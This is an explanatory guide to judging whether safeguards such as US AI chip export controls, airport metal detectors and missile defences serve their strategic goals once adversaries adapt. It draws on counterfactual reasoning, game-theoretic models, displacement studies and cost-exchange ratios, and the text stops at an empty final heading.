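# How to assess whether a technical safeguard serves strategic goals once adversaries adapt

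## What a technical safeguard is for, and how success is defined

A technical safeguard is a device, a rule on technology or a verification tool that a state uses to deny, limit or reveal what an adversary does. Examples include missile interceptors, inspections of nuclear plants and legal limits on the sale of advanced machinery. Each serves a strategic goal, which is the outcome its backers want, such as a lasting military lead. Adversaries adapt, meaning they change their behaviour to reach their own aims despite the safeguard. A safeguard can therefore work as designed without bringing the strategic goal any closer.

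The US controls on artificial intelligence (AI) chips are an example. Even if customs officers stopped every shipment of a listed chip to China, a Chinese company could still rent time on the same chips in a Malaysian data centre and train the same AI model. An official who counted only stopped shipments would miss this. Something like it seems to have happened in the mid-2020s. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a legal commentary on the agency that runs the controls, companies with headquarters in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent them abroad.

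### AI chips and the US controls on them

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of multiplications and additions at the same time. These operations make up most of the computation in training and running an AI model. In the field, "compute" means the computing power that such chips supply. US regulators rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Each multiply-and-add step counts as two operations. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has a TPP of 15,832, or 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers.

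The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge, gave its reasons for controlling these chips in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It said that models trained on them can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wanted them in order to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. Controlling chips is also more practical than controlling algorithms, because chips are physical goods that few companies can make and that a government can stop at a border.

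The controls date from October 7, 2022, when BIS restricted sales to China of advanced chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking equipment. In October 2023 it revised the technical thresholds and widened the list of countries. In January 2025 it published the AI Diffusion Rule, which imposed a worldwide licence requirement. Exporters did not have to comply until May 15, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, and BIS announced that month that it would withdraw the rule. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, and BIS published the licensing terms in the Federal Register on January 15, 2026. A rule on rented compute took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*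 (2026).

### From the safeguard to the goal

A safeguard is meant to serve its goal in three steps: it produces an output, the output changes what the adversary can do, and that change in capability advances the goal. For chips, the safeguard is the licence rule, and the output is chips that never reach a Chinese buyer. The capability is the compute, and so the AI models, that China's armed forces and intelligence services can use. The goal is American military superiority. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) describes the later steps: compute lets a company train and run advanced models, which can then support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Each step is an empirical claim that could turn out to be false.

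The step from rule to output can fail in several ways. A rule produces no output if nobody applies it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), for example, says it never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. A rule can also start too late. When companies asked for longer notice of new controls, BIS answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. Finally, goods can reach a forbidden user after a seemingly lawful sale, which trade officials call diversion.

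A safeguard can block goods without reducing the target's capability if the target gets the same thing another way, for example by renting it. The National Law Review describes another route, in which a Chinese company designs its own chips and has a foreign factory make them. Goods that do arrive may also add very little capability. In *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, a 2025 article, the serving US diplomat Darrow Godeski Merton recalls that Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers. A 1975 survey found many of them idle, while 85 percent of Soviet design offices still copied their drawings by hand. Counting each machine as a lost advantage would have overstated the damage.

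A little arithmetic shows how the first two steps combine. Let *s* be the share of the target's intended chip purchases that the control stops, and *u* the share of the stopped compute that the target replaces by other means. The target's compute then falls by *s* × (1 − *u*). If the control stops 90 percent of purchases and the target replaces 80 percent of what it lost, its compute falls by only 18 percent. Perfect enforcement at the border would raise that to 20 percent. Cutting replacement from 80 to 60 percent, with the border no tighter than before, would raise it to 36 percent. (The figures are invented. Real values of *u* are hard to come by.)

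The step from capability to goal is probably the hardest to check. Compute can support weapons development, but we can't infer from this how much weaker an army becomes when its suppliers have a fifth less compute. Engineers may get more out of the chips they have, or the military balance may depend on things that have little to do with AI models, such as shipyards or troop training. The safeguard can also weaken the country that imposes it, which shrinks that country's lead.

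### Performance, effectiveness and the counterfactual

A measure of performance counts what the safeguard does. Under the January 2026 licensing terms, for example, the exporter must certify that its total shipments of a product to China and Macau will not exceed 50 percent of what it ships to American customers for use in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test chips from every shipment before it leaves. Officials can verify both conditions and report full compliance.

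A measure of effectiveness shows whether the goal is getting closer. One example is the ratio of compute available to American AI developers to compute available to Chinese ones. Even with full compliance with the 50 percent cap, this ratio could take almost any value, because the cap applies to each product separately and doesn't cover Chinese-made chips or compute rented abroad. For years, renting out compute did not count as a violation. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that the export rules did not apply to a company providing computing capacity, because it shipped nothing to the user.

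In *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, Daniel Castro (2026) uses this distinction to argue against the controls. Castro is president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a research institute whose supporters include corporations. He was responding to a report of hundreds of attempts by Chinese military bodies to obtain Nvidia chips, which many policymakers had taken as a reason to tighten the rules. In his view, the controls were meant to preserve the American technological lead, not to make individual chips harder to get. He finds them failing by that standard because Huawei has expanded its research and production, Chinese models keep improving, and Chinese developers increasingly write software for Chinese hardware.

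Castro is right to ask about the lead, but his evidence mostly describes how things stand with the controls in force. Judging the controls also requires an estimate of how things would have stood without them. He does report that Huawei executives credit American policy with a part in the company's rise. This is some evidence that the policy helped cause it, but executives of a company under American restrictions have a strong incentive to say that the restrictions backfired.

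The counterfactual is what would have happened without the measure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the American lead in AI was 24 months when the controls began and is 12 months now. If the lead would have shrunk to 6 months without the controls, they have preserved 6 months of it. If it would have shrunk only to 15 months, they have shortened it by 3. The observed decline is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether the controls helped. The size of a gap is just as hard to interpret. In 1986, as Merton recounts, the CIA estimated that the Soviet semiconductor industry was eight to nine years behind the American one, but it judged export controls only "possibly" a factor and attributed the gap more to Soviet failings in production and management.

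The counterfactual is what would have happened without the safeguard, but people often take it to be the situation on the day of the decision. The political scientist David Baldwin illustrates the difference in his essay *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice* (Winter 1999–2000), using the partial grain embargo that the United States imposed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Some critics said that Washington should have done nothing. But it had already agreed to sell the Soviet Union 25 million tons of grain in 1980, so doing nothing would have meant completing the largest Russian grain deal on record. The baseline for a chip control likewise has to include the purchases that Chinese companies would otherwise have gone on to make.

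### Costs and alternatives

A control that leaves the adversary weaker than it would otherwise have been can still fail under the definition of success that the economist and strategist Thomas Schelling gave in 1958. As Merton quotes him, export controls are meant to reduce another country's military strength "sufficiently to warrant any costs" to the country that imposes them, and Schelling included the loss of its own military strength among those costs. A control that does the adversary great harm therefore fails if it does comparable harm at home, while a control with a small effect can succeed if it does almost no harm at home. If American companies are losing revenue and market share, as Castro complains, that loss is one of the costs, but it does not by itself determine whether the controls succeed.

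Baldwin adds that, because governments choose between courses of action, showing that a tool is poor requires showing that another available tool is better. One well-known study put the success rate of economic sanctions at 35 percent, which scholars commonly called low. Whether it is low depends on the alternatives. Estimates for starting a war ran from 40 to 72 percent, and Baldwin doubted even those, since the literature behind them seldom defined victory and often left out the costs. He argues that policymakers need to know how effective a measure will be, for which goals and against which targets, at what cost, and compared with which alternatives.

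He also borrows a correction from Herbert Simon, the theorist of decision-making. When an expensive measure achieves much more than a cheap one, the fair comparison is with the cheap one plus whatever the savings would buy. For example, a costly tracking system for exported chips has to do better than ordinary licensing plus the extra inspectors that the savings would pay for.

This standard is stricter than it may look. A government can say of nearly any weak measure that nothing better was on offer, but that defence fails if dropping the measure would have been better. Some measures do worse than nothing. In *Success and Failure in Foreign Policy*, Baldwin (2000) gives the example that an attempt to destabilise a regime can rally the population behind it. Critics have to meet the standard too. Castro recommends innovation, investment and sales abroad in place of tighter controls, but his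 comparison is incomplete because he doesn't estimate how much compute Chinese developers would have if American companies sold to them freely.

### Four goals that need different tests

An assessor needs a fixed goal to judge a safeguard against, but officials sometimes change it. In 2023 BIS said that its chip controls restricted exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance. In January 2026 it said its licensing conditions would ensure that China's computing capabilities did not exceed America's, which is a much easier target. Baldwin observes that politicians often announce modest goals so that they can claim victory later, and he thinks scholars have a duty to judge a policy by its makers' real goals. Officials may also state two goals as if they were one. BIS's 2023 case for controlling chips referred to "preventing or limiting" the development of dangerous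 weapons, but a measure can limit that development without coming close to preventing it.

Permanent denial is the most demanding goal. It fails if the target ever obtains the capability by any route, including production in its own factories, no matter how well border controls work. The amount of leakage that would defeat it depends on the item. A thief may need only one copy of a weapon design, but a few hundred smuggled chips are not enough for a large data centre.

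If the goal is delay, the assessor compares the date the target reaches the capability with the date it would have done so without the measure. The measure can succeed even if the target eventually gets the capability. Castro writes that "delays are not the same as strategic success", which is true if the government wanted permanent denial, but not if it wanted time and used it. His stronger point is that the controls may push China to build a self-sufficient industry sooner. If they do, the assessor has to subtract the time lost later from the time gained now.

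A government may also simply want to make the capability expensive. The political scientist Robert Pape objected to counting this as success, arguing that a policy has still failed if the target bears heavy costs but refuses to give in. Baldwin answers him with an example from Schelling. If your enemy buys a bullet and you buy a bulletproof vest, whether he spent his money well depends on how expensive your vest was, even though the bullet never touches you. So a leaky chip control can still succeed if it forces the target to pay smugglers or to train its models on worse hardware. The kind of expense matters, however, because money that China spends on chip factories leaves it with the factories, unlike money it pays to smugglers.

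The remaining goal is information or bargaining power, and a safeguard can succeed at either even if the goods are sold. Under the terms in the Federal Register, a company that wants to sell H200-class chips to China must list the remote users of those chips who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent companies are based there. This requirement succeeds if American officials learn something true that they would not otherwise have known, and can act on it. A control gives bargaining power only as long as the other side wants it lifted. Soviet diplomats lobbied hard against Western controls, which Merton considers perhaps the strongest indirect evidence that the controls worked. By contrast, Castro reports that Chinese industry associations and government agencies have in many cases opposed a return to American suppliers even when Washington eased its rules. To the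 extent that he is right, offering to lift the controls gives Washington less leverage than it used to.

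## How adversaries respond to a safeguard

How much of a lost capability an adversary replaces (the share *u* in the arithmetic above) depends on how it chooses to respond to the safeguard, so an assessor has to predict that choice. Much of the evidence on such choices comes from terrorism and ordinary crime, where governments have installed many safeguards and researchers have recorded what happened afterwards.

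### Four counter-moves

In *Breaching the Fortress Wall* (2007), Brian Jackson and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, studied how armed groups responded to the technology that governments used against them. They looked at Palestinian organisations such as Hamas, Jemaah Islamiyah in Southeast Asia, the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka, and the Provisional IRA in the United Kingdom. The technology ranged from surveillance and jamming to blast walls and forensic science. Jackson's team sorted the groups' responses into four classes.

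A group can change how it operates. The IRA kept its guns in central stores, handed them out just before an attack and took them back straight afterwards. As a result, the police learned little about who had fired a gun by matching it to a shooting. In all four cases, groups used people who did not fit the profile guards were looking for.

A group can also change its own technology. The Tamil Tigers used satellite phones because they knew the Sri Lankan government could not monitor them. A group can instead avoid the safeguard by operating elsewhere, as Jemaah Islamiyah did when it moved money through the Philippines and Thailand, where controls were looser. Finally, it can attack the safeguard. In 1992 the IRA bombed and badly damaged Northern Ireland's forensic science laboratory.

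The classes overlap. Hamas and the IRA, for example, both changed technology and avoided the safeguard when they acquired mortars to fire over defences. The classification is most useful as a checklist, and it also applies to other fields. A chip buyer who rents compute abroad avoids the control, while a state that fakes an inspection and a smuggler both change how they operate.

Jackson's team found that the groups had defeated a wide variety of technologies, but their cases can't show how often groups succeed in doing so. These groups had lasted long enough to learn, the IRA for about 30 years, and a group that failed to adapt might not have lasted as long. The researchers also relied partly on published sources, and they acknowledge that some technologies probably held up without being publicly reported.

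A safeguard can continue to burden an adversary that has learned to defeat it. The IRA could spoil the pictures from sophisticated cameras with baseball caps, which were almost no burden. But to counter listening devices, members had to keep searching their cars, buildings and weapons. RAND calls this continuing burden "drag". Officials told RAND's researchers that drag hurt the IRA more in England, where it relied on small detached cells, than in Northern Ireland, where it had people to spare.

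Given these cases, designers should have a "red team", people who play the adversary, try the four counter-moves on a safeguard before anyone builds it. They should also work out what an adversary would need to know to defeat it, and whether the adversary could learn that through trial runs. The IRA, for example, learned how many bomb-disposal teams were available and then planted more bombs and hoaxes than they could handle. Finally, designers should make the safeguard easy to alter, because a method that defeats a fixed safeguard will keep working.

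The team also advises considering how adapting will change the adversary. Israeli security measures gave Hamas a reason to strengthen its ties with Hizballah, the Lebanese armed group, as a source of expertise, and those ties could matter well beyond the problem that prompted them. The team also advises planners to include the risk of counter-moves in their budgets and keep some alternatives in reserve, because the two sides will keep responding to each other.

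### What a static estimate leaves out

Suppose an attacker would gain 100 from a successful attack and can take one of two routes. Route A succeeds with probability 0.8 and costs 10, so it is worth 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 on average. Route B succeeds with probability 0.6 and costs 15, so it is worth 45. The attacker therefore uses A. A new safeguard then cuts A's chance of success to 0.2.

A static estimate assumes that the attacker stays on A, where the safeguard cuts the chance of success by 0.6. But A is now worth only 10 and B is still worth 45, so the attacker moves to B. The chance of success then falls by only 0.2, from 0.8 to 0.6, which is a third of the static estimate. In the earlier notation, *u* is two thirds.

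The safeguard is also stronger than it needs to be. The attacker leaves A once A's chance of success drops below 0.55, the point at which both routes are worth 45. A weaker device that cut A's chance only to 0.56 would lead to fewer successful attacks, because the attacker would stay on A, where attacks would succeed slightly less often than on B.

Guarding B alone would achieve nothing, because the attacker isn't using it. If the defender guards both routes, the attacker's chance of success falls to 0.2 on A and 0.3 on B. B is then worth 15 to the attacker and A is worth 10, so the attacker takes B and succeeds 30 percent of the time. Guarding A alone lowers the attacker's chance of success by 0.2, but guarding both lowers it by 0.5. An agency that tested each guard separately would reject the one on B because it has no effect by itself.

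Let *p* be a route's chance of success, *c* its cost to the attacker and *V* the value of success to the attacker. The attacker takes the route with the highest *pV* − *c*, or gives up if no route scores above zero. The defender chooses its safeguards first, knowing that the attacker will choose this way. The benefit of a safeguard is the harm from the route the attacker would have taken without it, minus the harm from the route the attacker takes with it in place.

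### When the defender moves first

In most modern game-theoretic models of counterterrorism, according to *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023), the government acts first and the terrorists then choose their attacks. The government can make attacks harder, destroy the group's assets or make non-violent action easier. A guard at one site hinders only attacks on that site. Destroying assets weakens the group whichever attack it chooses, and a better peaceful alternative makes all violence less attractive.

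In *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, Powell (2007) works out how a defender should divide a limited budget among many sites, first when spending on one site does nothing for the others, and then when the defender can also pay for border defence or intelligence that protects them all. His later paper, *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, compares this with the older Blotto games, in which two sides divide their forces among several fronts at the same time. Blotto games often have very complicated solutions, but the solution is always simple when the defender moves first.

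In a hypothetical case, three sites are worth 90, 60 and 30 to an attacker, and a defender has 50 units to spend, each of which lowers a site's value by 1. If the defender divides the units in proportion to value, the sites end up worth about 65, 43 and 22, and the attacker chooses the first. If the defender spends everything on the first site, the attacker chooses the second, which is still worth 60. The defender does best by spending 30 on the first site, which brings it level with the second, and splitting the other 20 between them, which leaves both worth 50. The third site gets nothing because the attacker already prefers the other two.

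Suppose each unit spent at the border lowers the value of all three sites to the attacker by half a unit. While one site is clearly the most valuable, spending there is more effective than spending at the border, because each unit lowers the value of the attacker's best option by a full unit. Once all three sites are equally valuable, the border is the better place to spend, since a unit split among the sites lowers each by only a third of a unit. The more routes of roughly equal value an adversary has, the stronger the case for a safeguard that all of them must pass through.

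These results depend on what the attacker can see. In *A Two-Sided Optimization for Theater Ballistic Missile Defense*, Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2005) place missile interceptors to minimise the worst damage an attacker could do. They assume that the attacker knows where the interceptors are and that both sides know what every target is worth. This is a cautious assumption, since an attacker who knows less will often choose a less damaging attack. In *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, Powell (2007) considers a defender who knows better than the attacker which sites are weak. Spending heavily on a weak site protects it but may also reveal its weakness to the attacker.

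### The metal detectors of 1973

American airports installed metal detectors in 1973. The economist William Landes found in 1978 that far fewer hijackings followed, as the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* recounts. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) found the detectors more successful than three other American policies: tighter security at embassies, the Reagan administration's anti-terrorism laws and the 1986 air strike on Libya.

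These results concern the route that the detectors blocked. To find out what attackers did instead, Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, analyzed quarterly data on several kinds of transnational terrorist attack together, from 1968 to 1988. They used vector autoregression, which predicts the number of attacks of each kind from recent numbers of every kind. They added a term for the date when a policy began so they could see whether one kind of attack rose as another fell.

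Enders and Sandler found that after airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and sieges in which attackers held hostages in a building increased. Incidents involving diplomats also fell, although airport metal detectors do nothing to protect diplomats elsewhere. They concluded that some kinds of attack are substitutes, so that blocking one increases the other, while others are complements, which rise and fall together.

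This is good evidence that some attackers switched, but it doesn't show whether the detectors made people safer overall. That depends on how much each kind of attack increased or decreased and how many people each kind hurt. In work described by the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that when terrorists attacked people instead of facilities, the number of recorded incidents may have fallen while the harm to people rose.

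The evidence is also limited because it comes from a single policy change. The data include only 20 quarters from before the detectors, and the effects of anything else that changed in early 1973 could be mistaken for theirs. A systematic review of counterterrorism research, as summarised by the government department Public Safety Canada, found almost no high-quality evaluations. According to the review, the detectors reduced hijackings and "may" also have led attackers to switch to other attacks.

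### Crime that doesn't move

Criminologists call it displacement when a safeguard moves crime to another place, time, target or method. Many people think displacement is inevitable. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers tested this in 2009 using evaluations of situational crime prevention, measures such as locks, lighting and cameras that make a particular crime harder. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, they started with more than 200 evaluations. Of these, 102 had looked for displacement or its opposite, making 574 observations in total.

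Guerette and Bowers found displacement in 26 percent of the 574 observations. In 27 percent they found a "diffusion of benefits", meaning crime also fell where the measure did not apply. According to the Center's summary of the research, when crime did move, the increase elsewhere tended to be smaller than the reduction at the original site.

A safeguard can reduce crime against targets it doesn't protect, an effect called diffusion. On the Kirkholt housing estate in England, extra protection for some houses reduced burglary across the whole estate. Clarke and Weisburd suggest in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* that offenders are unsure how far the new risk extends and overestimate how much the rewards of crime have fallen. The effect may not last if offenders learn where the protection stops. It also seems unlikely to work on a foreign ministry that can read the regulations and see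 what they cover.

The percentages are rough. Two reviewers judged whether each observation was "consistent with" displacement, a loose test, and the Center advises readers to treat the numbers as a general guide. The evaluations averaged between five and six observations each, so the 574 observations are not independent. Evaluators who check neighbouring streets will also miss offenders who switch to a different crime, such as from burglary to fraud. Still, if offenders always switched and evaluators had any skill at detecting it, displacement should have appeared in far more than a quarter of the observations.

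The terrorism and crime findings are consistent if *V*, the value of success, differs between attackers. If success is worth only 20 to the attacker in the earlier two-route example, A is worth 0.8 × 20 − 10 = 6 without the safeguard, so the attacker uses it. With the safeguard, A is worth −6 and B is worth −3, so the attacker gives up. The chance of success falls from 0.8 to zero, a larger drop than the static estimate of 0.6. In this example, the safeguard stops attackers who value success at between 12.5 and 25, while those who value it more switch to B.

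A casual burglar will probably stop. An armed movement with a cause, or a government that considers a technology vital to its security, will probably switch to another method, at least while it has a tolerable alternative. The crime studies are therefore weak evidence that a rival state will give up. They are better evidence about a state's helpers, such as freight agents and small traders who break the rules for a modest profit and could make a living another way.

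### The dispute over fixed attack probabilities

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a model that ranked 28 biological agents by the risk that terrorists would use them. Experts estimated the probability of each step in an attack, such as choosing a target, choosing an agent and obtaining it. The model's builders multiplied these probabilities along each possible sequence of events and combined the result with the expected harm. DHS then asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the work.

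The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) sharply criticised the model's mathematics, complexity and treatment of terrorist behaviour. Its central complaint about behaviour was that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". Five members of the review committee repeated the case in a journal article, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They objected that experts had assessed terrorists' decisions as they would the probability of an earthquake or a reactor failure. They argued that analysts using this method before September 11, 2001 would have multiplied several small probabilities and concluded that the risk of an attack on the World Trade Center was insignificant.

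The September 11 analogy is weaker than it looks, because a risk model can account for the improbability of any one detailed scenario by adding up a great many of them. The more serious problem arises when someone uses the model to judge a safeguard. In the earlier example of the attacker with 100 to gain, suppose experts estimate a 70 percent chance that it will take route A and a 30 percent chance that it will take route B. The overall chance of success is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.74. If guarding A doesn't change which route the attacker is likely to take, the chance of success falls to 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32. If the attacker sees the guard and always takes B, it falls only to 0.6. Keeping the route probabilities fixed therefore makes the safeguard's benefit look three times as large, at 0.42 instead of 0.14.

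DHS (2008) replied that the experts had considered terrorists' aims and reasoning when they gave their estimates, so the model did allow for intelligent adversaries. It also criticized the proposed replacement models, in which the terrorist picks whatever attack does the most damage. It argued that even the US government, after a decade of work on such models, could not always predict the consequences of a biological attack, and that terrorists would know less. A realistic model, it said, would need data on the consequences terrorists expect, which nobody has. Finally, DHS cited a poll of risk analysts and a literature review, both of which it had commissioned, as evidence that specialists still disagreed about whether to use expert probabilities as inputs.

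DHS was right that an all-knowing attacker is unrealistic, but its first reply covers only the risk at the time the experts gave their estimates. Those estimates may well include how terrorists would respond to the defences of 2006, but not how they would respond to a vaccine the government buys in 2009. DHS would therefore have to ask the experts again for every safeguard it considered. The department did say it would adopt the Council's "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later editions, and it had already planned work on models of terrorists' decisions.

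An assessor can run the estimate twice, once for an attacker who never changes course and once for an attacker who sees everything and chooses perfectly. If the safeguard is worth its price in both cases, the dispute over how attackers adapt doesn't affect the decision. If it is worth its price only against the attacker who never changes course, the assessor needs evidence about what the actual adversary can observe.

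### Listing and ranking the routes

All of these methods need a list of the adversary's possible routes, and a missing route will spoil the estimate even if the arithmetic is right. The list should start from the adversary's aim, because the item the safeguard blocks is usually only one way of reaching it. Suppose a state wants precision parts for its missiles, and an export ban covers the machine tool that makes them. A list of ways to get the tool would leave out a workshop abroad that could make the parts.

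The four counter-moves then serve as prompts. What could the state do differently, what technology could it swap, where could it go instead, and could it disable the safeguard? People who did not design the measure should answer, with the adversary's past behaviour in front of them. For each route they should write down the cost, the time before it delivers anything, the skill it takes and how much of the aim it achieves. For the missile parts, with invented figures, the result might look like this:

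| Route | Cost | Time | Skill | Parts per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the tool through a front company | $3 million | 9 months | Low | 700 |
| Pay a foreign workshop to make the parts | $6 million | 4 months | Low | 500 |
| Use older machines and finish by hand | $8 million | 12 months | Medium | 400 |
| Build its own machine tool | $60 million | 6 years | High | 1,000 |

Adversaries run short of different things, so a single score combining cost, time and skill would hide which of these limits a particular adversary. It is better to rule out the routes that the adversary can't use, then rank the rest by how much they require of whatever it has least of. A state that can wait two years for parts will choose the front company, but if it needs them within six months, the workshop is its only option.

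Suppose officials propose stricter checks on buyers, which would close the front-company route completely. In a static estimate, the checks stop 700 parts a year. In practice, they would stop only 200 a year for the state with two years, because it would turn to the workshop, and none for the state with six months. The assessor then assumes the workshop is closed too, examines the adversary's remaining options, and repeats the process until the adversary's best option is to give up or the next safeguard would cost more than it is worth.

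Skill is the hardest column to fill in because an adversary can sometimes get it from others. The RAND researchers found that simple changes of practice spread easily between groups through written instructions, while new weapons took money, contacts and experimentation. Some factions that broke away from the IRA struggled to use its technology and returned to simpler methods, even though they included former IRA members. An entry of "high" should therefore come with a note on who might sell or teach the skill.

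Most of the entries will be guesses, so the assessor should give ranges and check whether the ranking changes within them. If the workshop could cost between $2 million and $10 million, a state short of money might prefer it to the front company even before the new checks begin. The assessor should also identify, for each route, a sign that the adversary is using it. In this example, officials should start watching orders at foreign workshops before they announce the checks, so they can tell new customers from old ones.

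## Comparing the cost of a safeguard with the cost of defeating it

If an adversary can get round a $10 million safeguard for $1 million, it can probably do the same to the next one, so the defender may run out of money first. Missile defence planners faced this problem in the 1960s, and the test they developed also works for locks on computer chips.

### Nitze's criteria

Under President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, the United States researched defences against nuclear missiles. In a speech in Philadelphia on February 20, 1985, Reagan's arms control adviser, Paul Nitze, said the defences should be deployed only if they worked, could survive an attack on themselves, and were cheaper to extend than to overcome. Time magazine's report the following week counted only the last two as criteria, while other writers count all three.

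Nitze's phrase for the last condition was "cost-effective at the margin". According to a press report from the time, put online by the Reagan Library (2025), this meant that overwhelming the defence would cost the Soviets more than maintaining it would cost the United States.

The condition follows from Nitze's strategic goal. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the speech records that he wanted both sides to cut their nuclear weapons, rely increasingly on non-nuclear defences and eventually abolish nuclear arms. A defence that the Soviets could cheaply overwhelm would give them a reason to build more missiles. A week after the speech, Deputy Secretary of State Kenneth Dam noted that the Soviets were already arguing that they would have to enlarge their missile force if the American programme went ahead.

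The cost-exchange ratio is the attacker's added cost of defeating a defence divided by the defender's added cost of restoring it. A ratio above 1 favours the defender. If an extra missile costs the attacker $2 million and the defender must spend $5 million to counter it, the ratio is 0.4. The ratio leaves out the cost of the first radars and interceptors, which a government should weigh separately before it builds anything.

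### Nike-X and the last move

Nike-X was a planned American missile defence of the 1960s, with nuclear-armed interceptors that could each protect an area about eight nautical miles in radius. *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008), Glenn Kent's memoir of his career as an Air Force general and analyst, describes an early Army study of the system. The Army assumed that the Soviets would fire two missiles at each target, and that each missile would carry one warhead and nine decoys that the radar could not tell from warheads. A battery with 40 interceptors could then fire two at each of the 20 objects. If each interceptor had an even chance of hitting, the battery had a 56 percent chance of stopping both warheads.

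Kent, who had taken a course at Harvard with Thomas Schelling, remembered Schelling's advice to think about which side has the last move. The Army had given the last move to the United States by assuming that the Soviets would settle their attack plan before the interceptors were in place. But the Soviets could watch the batteries being built and then choose their targets. They could attack undefended cities, or fire a third missile at a defended one. The battery would have no interceptors left by then, so the third warhead would certainly get through.

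Two analysts at Bell Telephone Laboratories, Robert Prim and Thornton Read, had already worked out how to plan a defence when the attacker moves last. In their scheme the defender charges a "price" for each target, which is the number of warheads the attacker must spend to be sure of destroying it. The price is proportional to what the target is worth, so every defended target offers the attacker the same return per warhead. Kent's example is a target with a price of four, defended by interceptors that each have an even chance of hitting:

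| Warhead | Interceptors fired at it | Chance it gets through | Chance the target is still standing | Expected share of the target destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Second | 1.59 | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Third | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Fourth | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The total is 4.59 interceptors. (Later analysts adjusted the method to use whole numbers, since a defender cannot fire a fraction of an interceptor.) In general, making the attacker use *p* missiles takes ln(*p*!) ÷ −ln(1 − *k*) interceptors, where *k* is the chance that one interceptor hits. Raising the number of missiles from four to five takes another 2.3 interceptors, or another 23 if every missile also carries nine decoys that look like warheads. Each further increase takes more interceptors than the one before.

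Kent also worked through a simplified national case, with 200 million people living in 1,600 target areas. Without a defence, 400 Soviet missiles could destroy areas holding half the population. With a Prim-Read defence of about 11,000 interceptors, the Soviets would need 1,000 missiles to do the same damage. They could offset the whole defence by adding 600 missiles, or one for every 18 interceptors. The defence would be cheaper than the added missiles only if 18 interceptors and their share of the radars cost less than one missile. A radar that could pick out the warheads would cut the number of interceptors per added missile to about two, so better radar could have improved the cost ratio more than cheaper interceptors.

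### The 1964 estimate

In 1964 Kent led a larger study of ways to limit the damage from a Soviet nuclear attack. It covered fallout shelters, missile defence, attacks on Soviet missile bases, anti-submarine warfare and defence against bombers. His team let the Soviet attack change in response to whatever the United States built. They estimated that the United States would have to spend $28 billion, including $12.8 billion on missile defence, for 70 percent of Americans to survive an attack by a Soviet force costing $37 billion.

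In the published study, the American cost of limiting damage was 0.8 times the Soviet cost of causing it at 70 percent survival, and 1.7 times at 90 percent. Kent's ratio is the inverse of the cost-exchange ratio defined above, which would be 1.25 and 0.59. On the published figures, defence was cheaper than attack at 70 percent survival.

His team realised belatedly that the official ruble-dollar exchange rate had made Soviet missiles look too expensive. When they assumed that the Soviets paid about what Americans would pay for similar missiles, the American cost rose to about twice the Soviet cost at 70 percent survival and probably six times at 90 percent. Changing this one assumption lowered the cost-exchange ratios to about 0.5 and 0.17 and reversed the result at 70 percent survival.

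The published figures may have a second problem. The published ratio of 0.8 appears to compare total spending, since $28 billion divided by $37 billion is 0.76, but Nitze's test concerns the next dollar spent. The two can differ a great deal because a sensible planner buys the cheapest protection first. The next dollar of American spending would then have bought less protection than the average dollar, which supports Kent's conclusion that causing damage was cheaper at the margin.

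Defense Secretary Robert McNamara saw the revised figures and told Kent that the United States probably would not win this race and should avoid it. He proposed a treaty to limit nationwide defences, and the two countries signed one in 1972.

An attacker may also have a cheaper option than adding missiles, such as using decoys. In 1991 Kent considered how much a Soviet defence of 200 interceptors would weaken an American attack with 1,000 warheads. He assumed that the interceptors would stop 140 warheads, which would reduce the damage by 14 percent. If the United States replaced 20 warheads with 400 light decoys, the defence would reduce the damage by 11 percent. With 800 decoys in the same space, it would reduce the damage by just under 9 percent.

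Estimates of the cost of such countermeasures can differ widely. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* (1985) cites a Soviet claim that countermeasures to Reagan's defences would cost only 1 to 2 percent as much as the defences. The foundation, a conservative research institute that supported the programme, argued that most countermeasures would cost more and work less well than critics alleged. Both sides had reasons to favour their own estimate, and neither could test it because the defences had not been built.

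### The cost of bypassing a lock

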